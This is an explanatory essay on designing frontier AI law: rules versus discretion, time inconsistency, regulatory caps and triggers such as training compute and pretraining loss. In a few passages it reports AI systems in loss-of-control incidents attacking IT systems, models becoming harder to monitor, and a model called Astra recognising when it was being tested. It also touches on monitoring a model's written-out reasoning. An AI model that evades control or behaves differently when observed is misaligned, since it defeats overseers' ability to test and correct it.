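# How to design rules for frontier AI development: transparency, predictability, and rules versus discretion

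## What the rules govern and what discretion means

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws and agreements that govern how companies develop general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The European Union and several US states already regulate this work. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws that would also moderate how soon more capable systems arrive, which he calls pacing.

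Anyone drafting a law on frontier AI development has to decide how much to settle in advance and how much to leave to a regulator's judgement. Developers can predict what the law will require if it settles everything in advance, but it may be badly wrong once the technology has changed. A regulator with full discretion can adapt to such changes, but developers then have no way to know what it will require next year.

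Even the word "frontier" involves a choice of this kind. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define a frontier model as a highly capable model, adaptable to many tasks, that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. They wrote "could" because many of the precautions they propose have to happen before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous. They also concede that their definition is too imprecise for a legal text.

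### How a developer makes and uses a frontier model

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs an enormous collection of text and computer code through the model and gradually adjusts its weights, the model's internal numbers, until it predicts the next word or piece of a word well. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes this as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. It gives the model broad abilities that nobody specified individually.

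Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers use this stage to make the model better at long tasks and to make it refuse dangerous requests.

Staff can then use the model inside the company before any customer has it, for example to write software, look for security holes or do research on the next model. The company releases the model when it gives customers access through a chat product or a programming interface, or publishes the weights for anyone to download. In practice the stages overlap, since a company can use an early version internally while still training a later one.

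A rule can apply at any of these points:

- Before pretraining. The law could require a risk assessment, or forbid the developer to start until its security is good enough. Anthropic has done something similar by choice. It moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve the protection of its weights and the model's alignment (how closely its behaviour follows what the developer intended), according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research runs continue.
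- Before internal use. Amodei wants a risk assessment here too.
- Before the model helps to build its successor. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait after training ends, during which it will not use a new frontier-advancing model for research meant to make the next generation more capable.
- Before release. New York's RAISE Act, for instance, will require a transparency report before or at the moment of deployment, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* sets out.
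- After release. Duties to report incidents belong here, and so does repeating the risk assessment when users discover that a model can do more than its developer thought.

People disagree about how early in this list the law should begin. An opinion piece in Observer argues for leaving development alone and checking models before release, much as drug regulators let laboratories experiment and then test what goes to pharmacies. The comparison works well for harm that comes from the public's use of the product, but less well for harm that starts inside the company. A thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and staff can use an unreleased model to build a stronger one, whereas a drug candidate does not help to design the next drug. Anderljung and colleagues argue for intervention during development, at deployment and afterwards. New York's law already covers a little of what happens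 inside companies. Large developers will have to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, though this duty to report does not stop anyone from using a model.

### Rules, standards and discretion

A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule because the lawmaker fixed its content in advance and applying it takes little judgement. "Drive safely" is a standard, which states a general aim and leaves a police officer or a court to decide afterwards what that aim required of a particular driver on a particular road.

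A driver who passes a school at 48 km/h on an icy morning has obeyed the rule but probably broken the standard. Another driver who does 56 km/h on a dry, empty road at four in the morning has broken the rule without endangering anyone. The rule can therefore allow dangerous driving and forbid safe driving, but both drivers knew what it required before they set out, and the police need only a radar gun to enforce it.

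Discretion is an official's freedom to choose among several lawful decisions. An officer who stops a speeding driver may be free to fine him, warn him or wave him on. Even a precise speed limit can therefore leave the officer much discretion over what happens to those who exceed it, so a drafter who wants to restrict discretion has to consider the penalty as well as the limit.

With a contingent rule, the lawmaker specifies in advance how the requirement changes with an observed condition, called the trigger. For example, a speed limit might be 100 km/h in the dry and 80 km/h in the rain. If a roadside sensor detects the rain, the limit changes without anyone exercising judgement, but if an officer decides whether it is raining, the officer has discretion over which limit applies. Speed is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the danger the lawmaker cares about.

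AI law already mixes these forms. The paper *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares two definitions in an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked. One was a standard, which covered models that perform at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The other was a rule, used as a placeholder, which covered models above a fixed amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. Discretion also comes in degrees. The order gave the Commerce Department broad freedom to write the lasting technical definition, while SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let its agency change only the compute figures in the definition.

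Amodei's proposed waiting period for AI that helps to build AI combines a rule, a standard and discretion. According to Mynavi News, frontier models whose capabilities have risen substantially (the standard) would have to wait roughly 60 to 90 days (the rule), and the responsible agency could extend the wait (discretion).

### Four properties of a rule

A hypothetical law might require a developer to stop training once its model completes a fixed list of hacking tasks. Such a law can be judged on four properties: transparency, non-discretion, contingency on observed conditions, and comprehensive coverage. A drafter would like to have all four, but they conflict with one another.

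The law is transparent if outsiders can read the list, learn the result and see whether the developer stopped. This lets the public check both the regulator and the company, and it also helps the company. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that when the scope of a law is unclear, some firms do more than they need to out of caution and others do too little and suffer for it. But transparency can also undermine the test on which a contingent rule depends, because a published list tells the developer which tasks its model should fail if the developer wants to avoid stopping. The paper cites Goodhart's law on this point, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Keeping the list secret would protect the test but prevent the public from checking it.

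If the stop follows automatically from the result, the law is non-discretionary. Two developers with the same result get the same treatment, and neither gains anything by lobbying the official. The weakness of such a law is that the test may be wrong. One of the tasks may contain an error that lets harmless models pass it, or a model may be dangerous in a way the list does not mention. An official with discretion could deal with either case. Non-discretion therefore conflicts with contingency whenever the condition requires a person's assessment and an instrument cannot simply measure it.

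A contingent rule imposes its burden only when the danger appears, so the developer of a harmless model can carry on. A legislature can pass such a rule before it knows when, or whether, the danger will appear. Amodei's fifth principle for legislation takes this approach. It makes safety and security requirements depend on a model's level of capability and lets the authorities halt training or deployment when a developer does not meet them. But each added condition makes the law more complex. Someone has to measure whether the condition is met, and outsiders who cannot see the measurement have to take it on trust. A law with a dozen triggers may fit the facts better than a law with one, but far fewer people will be able to tell whether anyone is applying it properly.

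Comprehensive coverage means that the law reaches every developer, model and activity that creates the same risk. Without it, a company that has to stop training loses ground to one that does not, and the dangerous work moves to wherever the law does not apply. UA.News quotes Amodei as saying that only legislation can secure widespread compliance. But a single fixed requirement suits developers less well the more they vary, which increases the pressure for exemptions. If an official grants those exemptions case by case, the law again depends on discretion. New York wrote its exemptions into the statute by imposing the heavier duties only on developers whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. This rule is easy to apply, but it gives a smaller company with an equally capable model lighter duties.

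### Why frontier AI is hard to write rules for

Speed limits work partly because cars change slowly and the police can see them. Frontier AI has neither advantage.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues judged that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety. In November 2026, several European civil-society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the situation had changed within the year. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they wrote that the latest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, had acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities, and that capable systems had attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents. The signatories are campaigning for stricter enforcement, so their assessment is not neutral, but the European Commission was concerned enough to question OpenAI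 and Anthropic about recent incidents.

Legislation moves more slowly than AI development. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and the law takes effect nine months later, on 1 January 2027. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EU's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, have slipped to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. Anthropic plans in weeks, and the delay it announced for its next model was about six weeks. If a statute names a particular test, that test may be out of date before the statute takes effect. A model's abilities can also grow after release without new pretraining, because developers and users find better ways to use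 it.

The other difficulty is that the developer sees a new capability before anyone else does. It runs the training, chooses most of the tests and keeps the logs, so a regulator knows mostly what the developer has sent it. New York, for example, gives a company 72 hours to report a serious incident. Infobae reports that the 72 hours begin when the company determines that an incident has happened, or learns of facts that make it reasonable to believe so. A company that looks less carefully may therefore have a later deadline.

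European regulators have similar trouble. The EU AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk reports that three months later the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The open letter criticises EU law for basing its most demanding duties on what developers declare about themselves, and calls for staff and tools to verify claims about compute use and test results.

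One remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with nearly the same access to a developer's systems as an employee. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They can narrow the gap between what the company and outsiders know, but they can do little about what the company itself has missed. Anderljung and colleagues stress that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. This is awkward for a contingent rule, because its trigger depends on information from the company it would restrain, and the company may not have that information yet.

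### Laws and accords in early December 2026

The instruments now in place range from binding EU law to a voluntary promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported its launch on 29 September. The signatories agreed dates for some of their commitments at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

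William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) describes the changes made to the EU's AI Act on 2 December. They concern sexual imagery and the marking of AI output, and do not alter the duties for general-purpose models. Congress has not enacted a federal law on frontier developers. Representative Lori Trahan is reportedly reworking the main bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

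It is unclear whether California's SB 813, a 2025 bill on independent certification of AI models, has become law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* suggests it has not, since the article compares state frameworks already adopted and names only SB 53 for California.

| Instrument | Status | Key dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In force | Duties since 2 August 2025; power to fine since 2 August 2026 | Legal 500 |
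| California SB 53 | In force | Since January 2026 | The Paypers |
| California SB 813 | Bill; enactment unconfirmed | Introduced in 2025 | – |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, not yet in force | Registration portal open since 10 November 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Infobae |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, not yet in force | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | The Paypers |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Launch 29 September 2026; external auditors due by 31 December 2026; internal standards due by 31 January 2027 | CNA |

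## When a fixed rule beats case-by-case judgement

A drafter first has to decide how firmly the law should bind the regulator. One reason to bind it is time inconsistency, which arises when the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out when the moment comes. Without this problem, there seems little reason to bind the regulator, because with discretion it can do whatever a good rule would have required and can also depart from the rule when a case is unusual. Fischer (1988) notes that until 1977, when the idea of time inconsistency changed the argument, the general case for rules in monetary policy faced the objection that a central bank could always adopt a desirable policy by discretion.

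### Time inconsistency

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with houses on a flood plain. Suppose it is best for society that nobody builds there, but once people have built, the best remaining option is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. The government could announce that it will never build dams, and if people believed this, they would live somewhere else. But they can work out that the government will protect them once they and others have built houses. So they build the houses, and army engineers then build the dams.

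Once the houses are there, the government in this example is right to build the dams. Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem arises even when everyone agrees on the goal and the government knows exactly what its actions will do. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* uses compensation for flood victims as its example instead of dams, and points out that the public learns from how policymakers have behaved before. Each bailout therefore makes the next "no bailouts" announcement harder to believe.

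The mathematics is short. Let x₁ and x₂ be what people do in two periods, π₁ and π₂ the government's policies, and S the welfare of society. People choose x₁ with an eye to the policy they expect later, so x₁ depends on π₂. A government that waits until the second period chooses π₂ so that

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

A government that commits itself in advance chooses π₂ so that

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂x₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁] = 0

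The additional term is the effect of the expected policy on people's earlier behaviour, multiplied by what that behaviour is worth to society. A government deciding in the second period leaves it out because the earlier behaviour has already happened. The term is zero if people would have behaved the same whatever they expected, or if their earlier behaviour makes no difference to society. In either case, deciding at the time is as good as committing in advance. A drafter can therefore ask whether developers will act differently today because of how they expect the regulator to use a proposed power. If they will not, time inconsistency gives no reason to restrict that power.

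Lawmakers have accepted the argument in the case of patents. Once an invention exists, society would do best to let everyone copy it, but few people would invent anything if they expected that. Legislatures therefore fix the length of a patent beforehand. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* applies the same reasoning to taxation and bank supervision.

### An example with an unsafe model

Suppose a law lets a regulator block the release of any model without adequate safeguards, and the regulator announces it will do so. A developer is about to spend 100 on training. Safeguards would cost it another 30, including sales lost through delay, and a released model would bring in 160. These figures are invented, and the public's payoff below leaves out the developer's profit.

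| What the developer does | What the regulator does | Developer's payoff | Public's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds safeguards | Allows release | +30 | +50 |
| Skips safeguards | Waives the requirement | +60 | −10 |
| Skips safeguards | Blocks release, no rival close | −100 | 0 |
| Skips safeguards | Blocks release, rival close | −100 | −30 |

The unsafe model gives the public a benefit of 50 but an expected harm of 60, for a net value of −10. If the regulator blocks it when a rival is close, the public loses 30, because customers move to a foreign company whose model the regulator cannot inspect.

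When the regulator has to decide, the developer has already spent the 100, and blocking the model will not bring it back. If no rival is close, blocking yields 0 and waiving the requirement yields −10, so the regulator blocks. The developer expects this and builds the safeguards. If a rival is close, blocking yields −30 and waiving still yields −10, so the regulator waives. The developer expects this too, so the threat to block isn't credible, even if the regulator meant it when making it. The developer skips the safeguards and earns 60 instead of 30, and the public gets −10 when it could have had 50.

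If the statute had removed the power to waive, the developer would have built the safeguards to avoid a loss of 100, and the regulator would not have had to block anything.

With these figures, the developer builds the safeguards if it thinks the chance of a block is above about 19%, because it has so much to lose. This is a point in favour of discretion, since a regulator known to block models sometimes may be enough of a deterrent. But the threshold rises if a blocked model is still worth something to the developer. If the developer can use the model internally and so loses only 10 from a block, it will skip the safeguards unless it thinks the chance of a block is above 43%.

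So far the example has assumed that the regulator can always tell a safe model from an unsafe one. Suppose instead that the law relies on a fixed test, which sometimes fails a model with good safeguards. A careful developer whose model fails loses 130, the cost of training plus safeguards. If the chance of such an error is above about 19%, the developer expects to lose money and does not train the model. With a test that unreliable, it may be better to let an official correct the result.

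Kydland and Prescott mention another solution to the flood plain problem, a law against building the houses, which would spare the government from standing by while they flood. The equivalent for AI is to check the safeguards before pretraining, when the developer has not yet spent the money and a refusal would delay its work rather than block a finished product. Amodei's proposal to require risk assessments before training would move the decision in this direction. It would also help if the law covered the rival, because the regulator in the example gives way only when a rival is close.

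### The cost of writing a rule

Rules cost more to prepare than standards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treats the choice between them largely as a question of when officials decide what the law requires. They research a rule before anyone acts, but work out what a standard requires afterwards, and only for the cases that arise. Research done in advance is wasted if few cases follow, but it saves money if many do, because nobody has to work out the answer again each time.

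Suppose a detailed rule on testing models for hacking ability costs $20 million to prepare and $0.2 million to apply to each model. A standard requiring "adequate testing" costs $2 million to write, but each model then costs $2 million in legal advice, expert reports and officials' time. For n models the two cost the same when

20 + 0.2n = 2 + 2n

which gives n = 10. With fewer than ten models the standard is cheaper, and with more than ten the rule is.

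Frontier AI has few cases compared with road traffic. If six developers each produce two new models a year, the law applies to twelve models a year and the rule takes ten months to pay for itself, by which time it may be out of date. If the rule's errors cost on average $1 million more per model than the standard's errors, the rule takes about 23 models, or nearly two years, to break even.

A fixed rule may suit only some parts of a law. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents works as a fixed rule because it can stay the same while the models change. Naming a particular hacking test in the law works badly, since the test may be out of date within months.

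Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is. A rule can have any level of detail. If a rule based on one measurement keeps covering harmless models, the remedy may be a more detailed rule rather than having an official decide each case.

The calculation treats the developer's costs as known, which favors the standard. Often only the developer knows what a safeguard would cost it, and under a standard it has a reason to exaggerate, because an official who believes the figure may require less. Under a rule, the developer gains nothing by exaggerating once the legislature has fixed the requirement, although it may well have exaggerated while the legislature was drafting.

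### Discretion under a cap

The law can also set a limit and leave the official free within it. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) finds conditions under which this is the best arrangement available.

In their model a central bank knows something about the economy that the public does not, so it would be wasteful to ignore its judgement. But the bank is also tempted to create surprise inflation, because inflation above what people expected lowers unemployment. The order of events matters. People first agree wages on the basis of the inflation they expect, the bank then sees its private information, and finally it chooses the inflation rate. In the benchmark version the loss to society is

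½[(U + x − μ)² + (μ − θ)²]

where μ is inflation, x is the inflation people expected, θ is the bank's private information about how much inflation the situation calls for, and U is the natural rate of unemployment. Left to itself, the bank chooses μ = (U + x + θ)/2. A higher U makes it choose more inflation whatever θ is, so U measures how strong the temptation is.

Athey and her co-authors show that the best society can do is legislate a maximum inflation rate and let the central bank choose any rate up to it. The following figures come from applying their formula with U = 0.375 and θ equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1.

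| Arrangement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Inflation fixed at zero | 0.237 |
| Full discretion | 0.224 |
| Discretion under a cap of 0.25 | 0.188 |

The cap binds half the time in this case. With no temptation (U = 0), the best cap is so high that it never binds. As the temptation grows, the best cap falls, and once U reaches 1 the bank has no discretion left.

The cap is therefore tighter when the temptation is stronger and looser when the private information matters more. In the working-paper version, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2004) add that the cap would normally vary with conditions that everyone can observe, which makes it a contingent rule. They also say that an official with no special knowledge should have no discretion, because society could have written down the best policy just as well. The result depends on a technical condition about how the private information is distributed.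 If that condition fails, the best arrangement may also depend on the bank's past reports. The analysis excludes opt-outs for rare emergencies, which Athey and her co-authors say everyone accepts.

An AI regulator under pressure from a close rival is tempted to be lenient, so the equivalent of the inflation cap is a minimum requirement that the regulator may exceed but not reduce. Amodei's 60-to-90-day waiting period for AI that helps to build AI has this form, since the agency could extend it. But some regulators are tempted to be strict, because the public will blame them for an accident, while hardly anyone notices when a useful product arrives a year late. If the drafter expects that kind of regulator, the law also needs a maximum requirement.

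Regulators may well become more tempted to be lenient. Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast episode from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that pauses will set companies back further once AI research is automated. Today a company that stops for a month falls about a month behind. If a rival's AI could do all the work of AI research, the rival might make several months' progress in that time. By the logic of the cap, a regulator should have less room for leniency as AI research approaches full automation.

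Discretion is easier to justify when the regulator has its own knowledge to draw on. An agency that runs its own tests, or has evaluators inside the companies, knows things that a legislature could not have put into a rule. The case for discretion is much weaker if the agency mostly reads what developers send it.

### Starting with principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that lawmakers at first require developers to follow high-level principles, for example that frontier systems should be safe and secure. Regulators and third parties should closely oversee how developers comply, and governments should urgently build up their regulators' capacity. The requirements should probably become more specific over time, and a few could be specific from the start.

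They give seven assumptions as their reasons:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to invent better practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
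- Frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

Schuett and colleagues say that anyone who rejects these assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules. They also expect rules to encourage box-ticking, where a company does what the text requires without thinking much about whether the model is safe.

Schuett and colleagues' position appears to conflict with the work on monetary policy. They count regulators' limited knowledge among their reasons for avoiding detailed rules, while Athey and her co-authors would give an ill-informed official no discretion. But the monetary model assumes that society understands the economy well enough to write a good rule without the central bank's help, and Schuett and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet do this for frontier AI. Their approach also gives much of the discretion to the developer, who has the knowledge, and asks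 the regulator to check the result.

The developer also has a conflict of interest, so its risk assessments can be trusted only if they are checked well. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk assessments but cannot see how to specify one that an unwilling company would find hard to game. His example is Anthropic, which wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 separate from its own safety policy. He thinks this shows that a company will prepare one document for the law and another for real use. There may be a more innocent explanation, since a company could reasonably want its own policy to cover more than the law does. But a regulator that saw only the legal document would still know less than it should.

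None of the seven assumptions concerns whether the regulator will carry out its threats. This gap matters because a regulator can back down less visibly under a principle than under a fixed rule. To avoid blocking a model under a fixed rule, it has to waive the rule, which others may notice, whereas under a principle it can decide that the safeguards are "adequate". A drafter who accepts the case for principles can still keep some of the benefit of a rule by leaving the choice of safeguards open but fixing when the developer must demonstrate them and what happens if it does not.

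### Companies' own commitments

Companies face time inconsistency when they make promises about their own conduct. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for developing models with dangerous capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

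OpenAI had already given itself similar leeway. Rodriguez reports that in 2025 the company updated its safety framework to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

The example of the unsafe model would lead one to expect these changes. In both cases, the company's restraint depends on what its rivals are doing, and it could rewrite the promise without anyone's permission. Rodriguez complains more generally that each company sets its own limits, evaluates its own models and can change the limits whenever it likes. If one company relaxes its safeguards, it may also start a chain reaction by giving the next company the excuse its own policy requires to do the same.

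The changes can be partly defended, even if they also broke promises. A pause by one company may do little for the public if its rivals carry on. A pledge with an escape clause may also be more honest than an absolute one that the company would abandon under pressure. The weakness of these clauses is that the company itself judges whether the condition has been met. An escape clause in a law could leave that judgement to someone else.

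The companies have also accepted delays that appear to put them at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI says that in September 2026 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed pretraining from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, according to Amodei, no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders, in addition to the dozens who had already moved. Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart.

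The unsafe-model example explains this behaviour poorly because it omits several reasons for a company to hold back. Amodei describes one of them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, it asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A company also has selfish reasons to protect its weights from theft, since they are its most valuable property.

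It is hard to tell how much the delays cost. Tech Trenches' sceptical newsletter article *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The article does offer some evidence that the delay is real, since Anthropic had mentioned it in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but an index provider was adding them to its indexes that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

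Rodriguez says that outside testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether its Astra model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. A company that has stopped a training run can apparently still release a model with unresolved safety questions, so the voluntary pauses are weak evidence of what either company will do next time.

The pauses were case-by-case judgements, with each company deciding how long to wait. They show that a developer with discretion sometimes chooses caution even when it has to give something up. But they do not help a rival that also wants to wait and needs to know beforehand that others will. OpenAI complains that it is in this position, making consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a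 complete solution".

### Where the comparison with monetary policy fails

The economic results came out of models of inflation, and several of their assumptions fit frontier AI badly.

Kydland and Prescott assume that society agrees on what it wants. People do dislike both inflation and unemployment, even if they weigh them differently. But they disagree about whether AI's worst harms are likely at all, and so about how much delay is worth accepting. A legislature that binds future regulators may therefore be fixing one side's view of the risk while the evidence is poor, not just keeping regulators from abandoning an agreed goal.

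Frontier AI also differs from the monetary model in who holds the private information. In the model, the central bank holds it, and the public consists of many people, none of whom can influence the bank alone. In frontier AI, a few developers hold most of the information and can lobby the regulator directly. This strengthens the case against letting officials negotiate requirements with each company.

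Athey and her co-authors also assume that the central bank's private information in one period is unrelated to its private information in the next. AI capabilities build on one another, so a limit that was sensible for last year's models may be far too loose or too strict for this year's. Mistakes can also be harder to undo. A central bank can usually correct a bad decision later, but no regulator can recall a model once its weights have been stolen or published. The risk of permanent harm is a reason to tighten the limit on leniency, but rapid change makes it more likely that the limit is set at the wrong level.

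Surprises in AI are also too common to treat as exceptions. Economists can set aside unusual events and still have a theory of ordinary monetary policy, but each new generation of AI models may bring a capability or a kind of incident that nobody foresaw. If the law let the regulator depart from the rule for every surprise, the regulator would soon have full discretion again.

Environmental law may be a closer model for frontier AI rules than central banking. Athey and her co-authors observe that legislatures normally write environmental rules and leave the regulator limited discretion in applying them, and they ask why monetary policy should be so different. An environmental regulator can usually measure the pollutant, and a central bank can put the inflation rate into the Taylor rule, a formula for setting interest rates, but frontier AI has no equivalent measure of danger. Rodriguez reports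 that Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, so even good behaviour in a test may not show how the model behaves elsewhere.

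## Choosing what the rule measures

Without a direct measure of danger, a contingent rule for frontier AI needs a trigger that stands in for it. The candidates include training compute, pretraining loss, scores on capability tests, the speed-up of AI research, and estimates of the risk itself. A drafter can put each of them to five tests:

- It tracks the risk. Models beyond the limit are more dangerous than models short of it.
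- Someone can observe it in time, before the harm that the rule should prevent.
- Outsiders can verify it without relying on the developer's word.
- It is comparable across developers, so that the same number means the same thing at OpenAI and at Anthropic.
- It is costly to game. A developer that wants a more convenient reading has to give up something it values.

No candidate measure passes all five tests. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, but it can measure the model's loss only once pretraining is underway and its full capabilities only after reinforcement learning. Later measurements reflect the finished model better, but they leave the regulator less time to act.

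### Training compute

For a typical language model, pretraining takes roughly six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 500 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This model would be above the European threshold and below the American ones. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act's heavier duties for systemic risk apply to such models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the Chinese technology news article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026).

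Compute does well on four of the tests. Developers can estimate it before they spend anything, and an operation is the same thing at every company. An inspector can compare the claimed total with the number of chips and how long they ran. *Legal Considerations* also describes compute as difficult to manipulate and more closely correlated with performance than model size or dataset size.

Training compute does worse at tracking the risk. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) pointed out that frontier AI laws are largely based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs are the way to more advanced capabilities. He saw growing evidence that this approach was reaching its limits and that companies were turning to inference-time reasoning, in which a model works at length on a problem before it answers. This reasoning happens after training, so it adds nothing to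 the training total. Reinforcement learning does add to the total if the law counts it, but the total does not show how much each operation improved the model's capabilities.

Pretraining has improved quickly since then, but better algorithms have weakened the threshold anyway. In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Some models apparently did exceed that figure, but a rule that applied model by model would have missed several of the most capable systems in the world. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. 机器之心 reports that he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because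 experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. A limit on a single training run doesn't cover most of that use.

No outsider has confirmed the disclosure. But it supports stricter thresholds, so a company hoping to avoid regulation would have had little reason to make it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. That would cover more of the capable models but also more harmless ones, and any fixed threshold will become outdated as algorithms improve.

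Lawmakers have tried three ways to correct for what compute misses:

- The EU treats 10²⁵ FLOP as sufficient but not necessary. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, taking into account matters such as benchmark results and the number of users.
- President Biden's executive order set a much lower figure, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, where less compute might already be dangerous.
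- The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 also covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained on 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024.

The biological threshold is still a plain rule. The European and Californian additions track the risk better but require someone to judge what counts as equivalent performance.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For every position in the text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the loss over N tokens is

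L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Suppose a model gave probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50% to three correct tokens. Its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 3, or 0.92. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 2.5 equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using this measure to set shared limits on AI development. He also disclosed the scores of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, although companies normally keep such scores secret. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Each probability in the table is the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token, calculated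 from the loss on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of written-out reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
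| Model used on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results |
| Window still ahead | 0.68 to 0.7 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

Pachocki argues that new and surprising abilities come mainly from better pretraining, and that later stages mostly bring out what is already there. Benchmarks go out of date once models solve them, whereas OpenAI has tracked loss in much the same way for years. He expects that AI systems could produce many advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, too quickly for research on monitoring to keep up. He concludes that developers should commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another system reads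 the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

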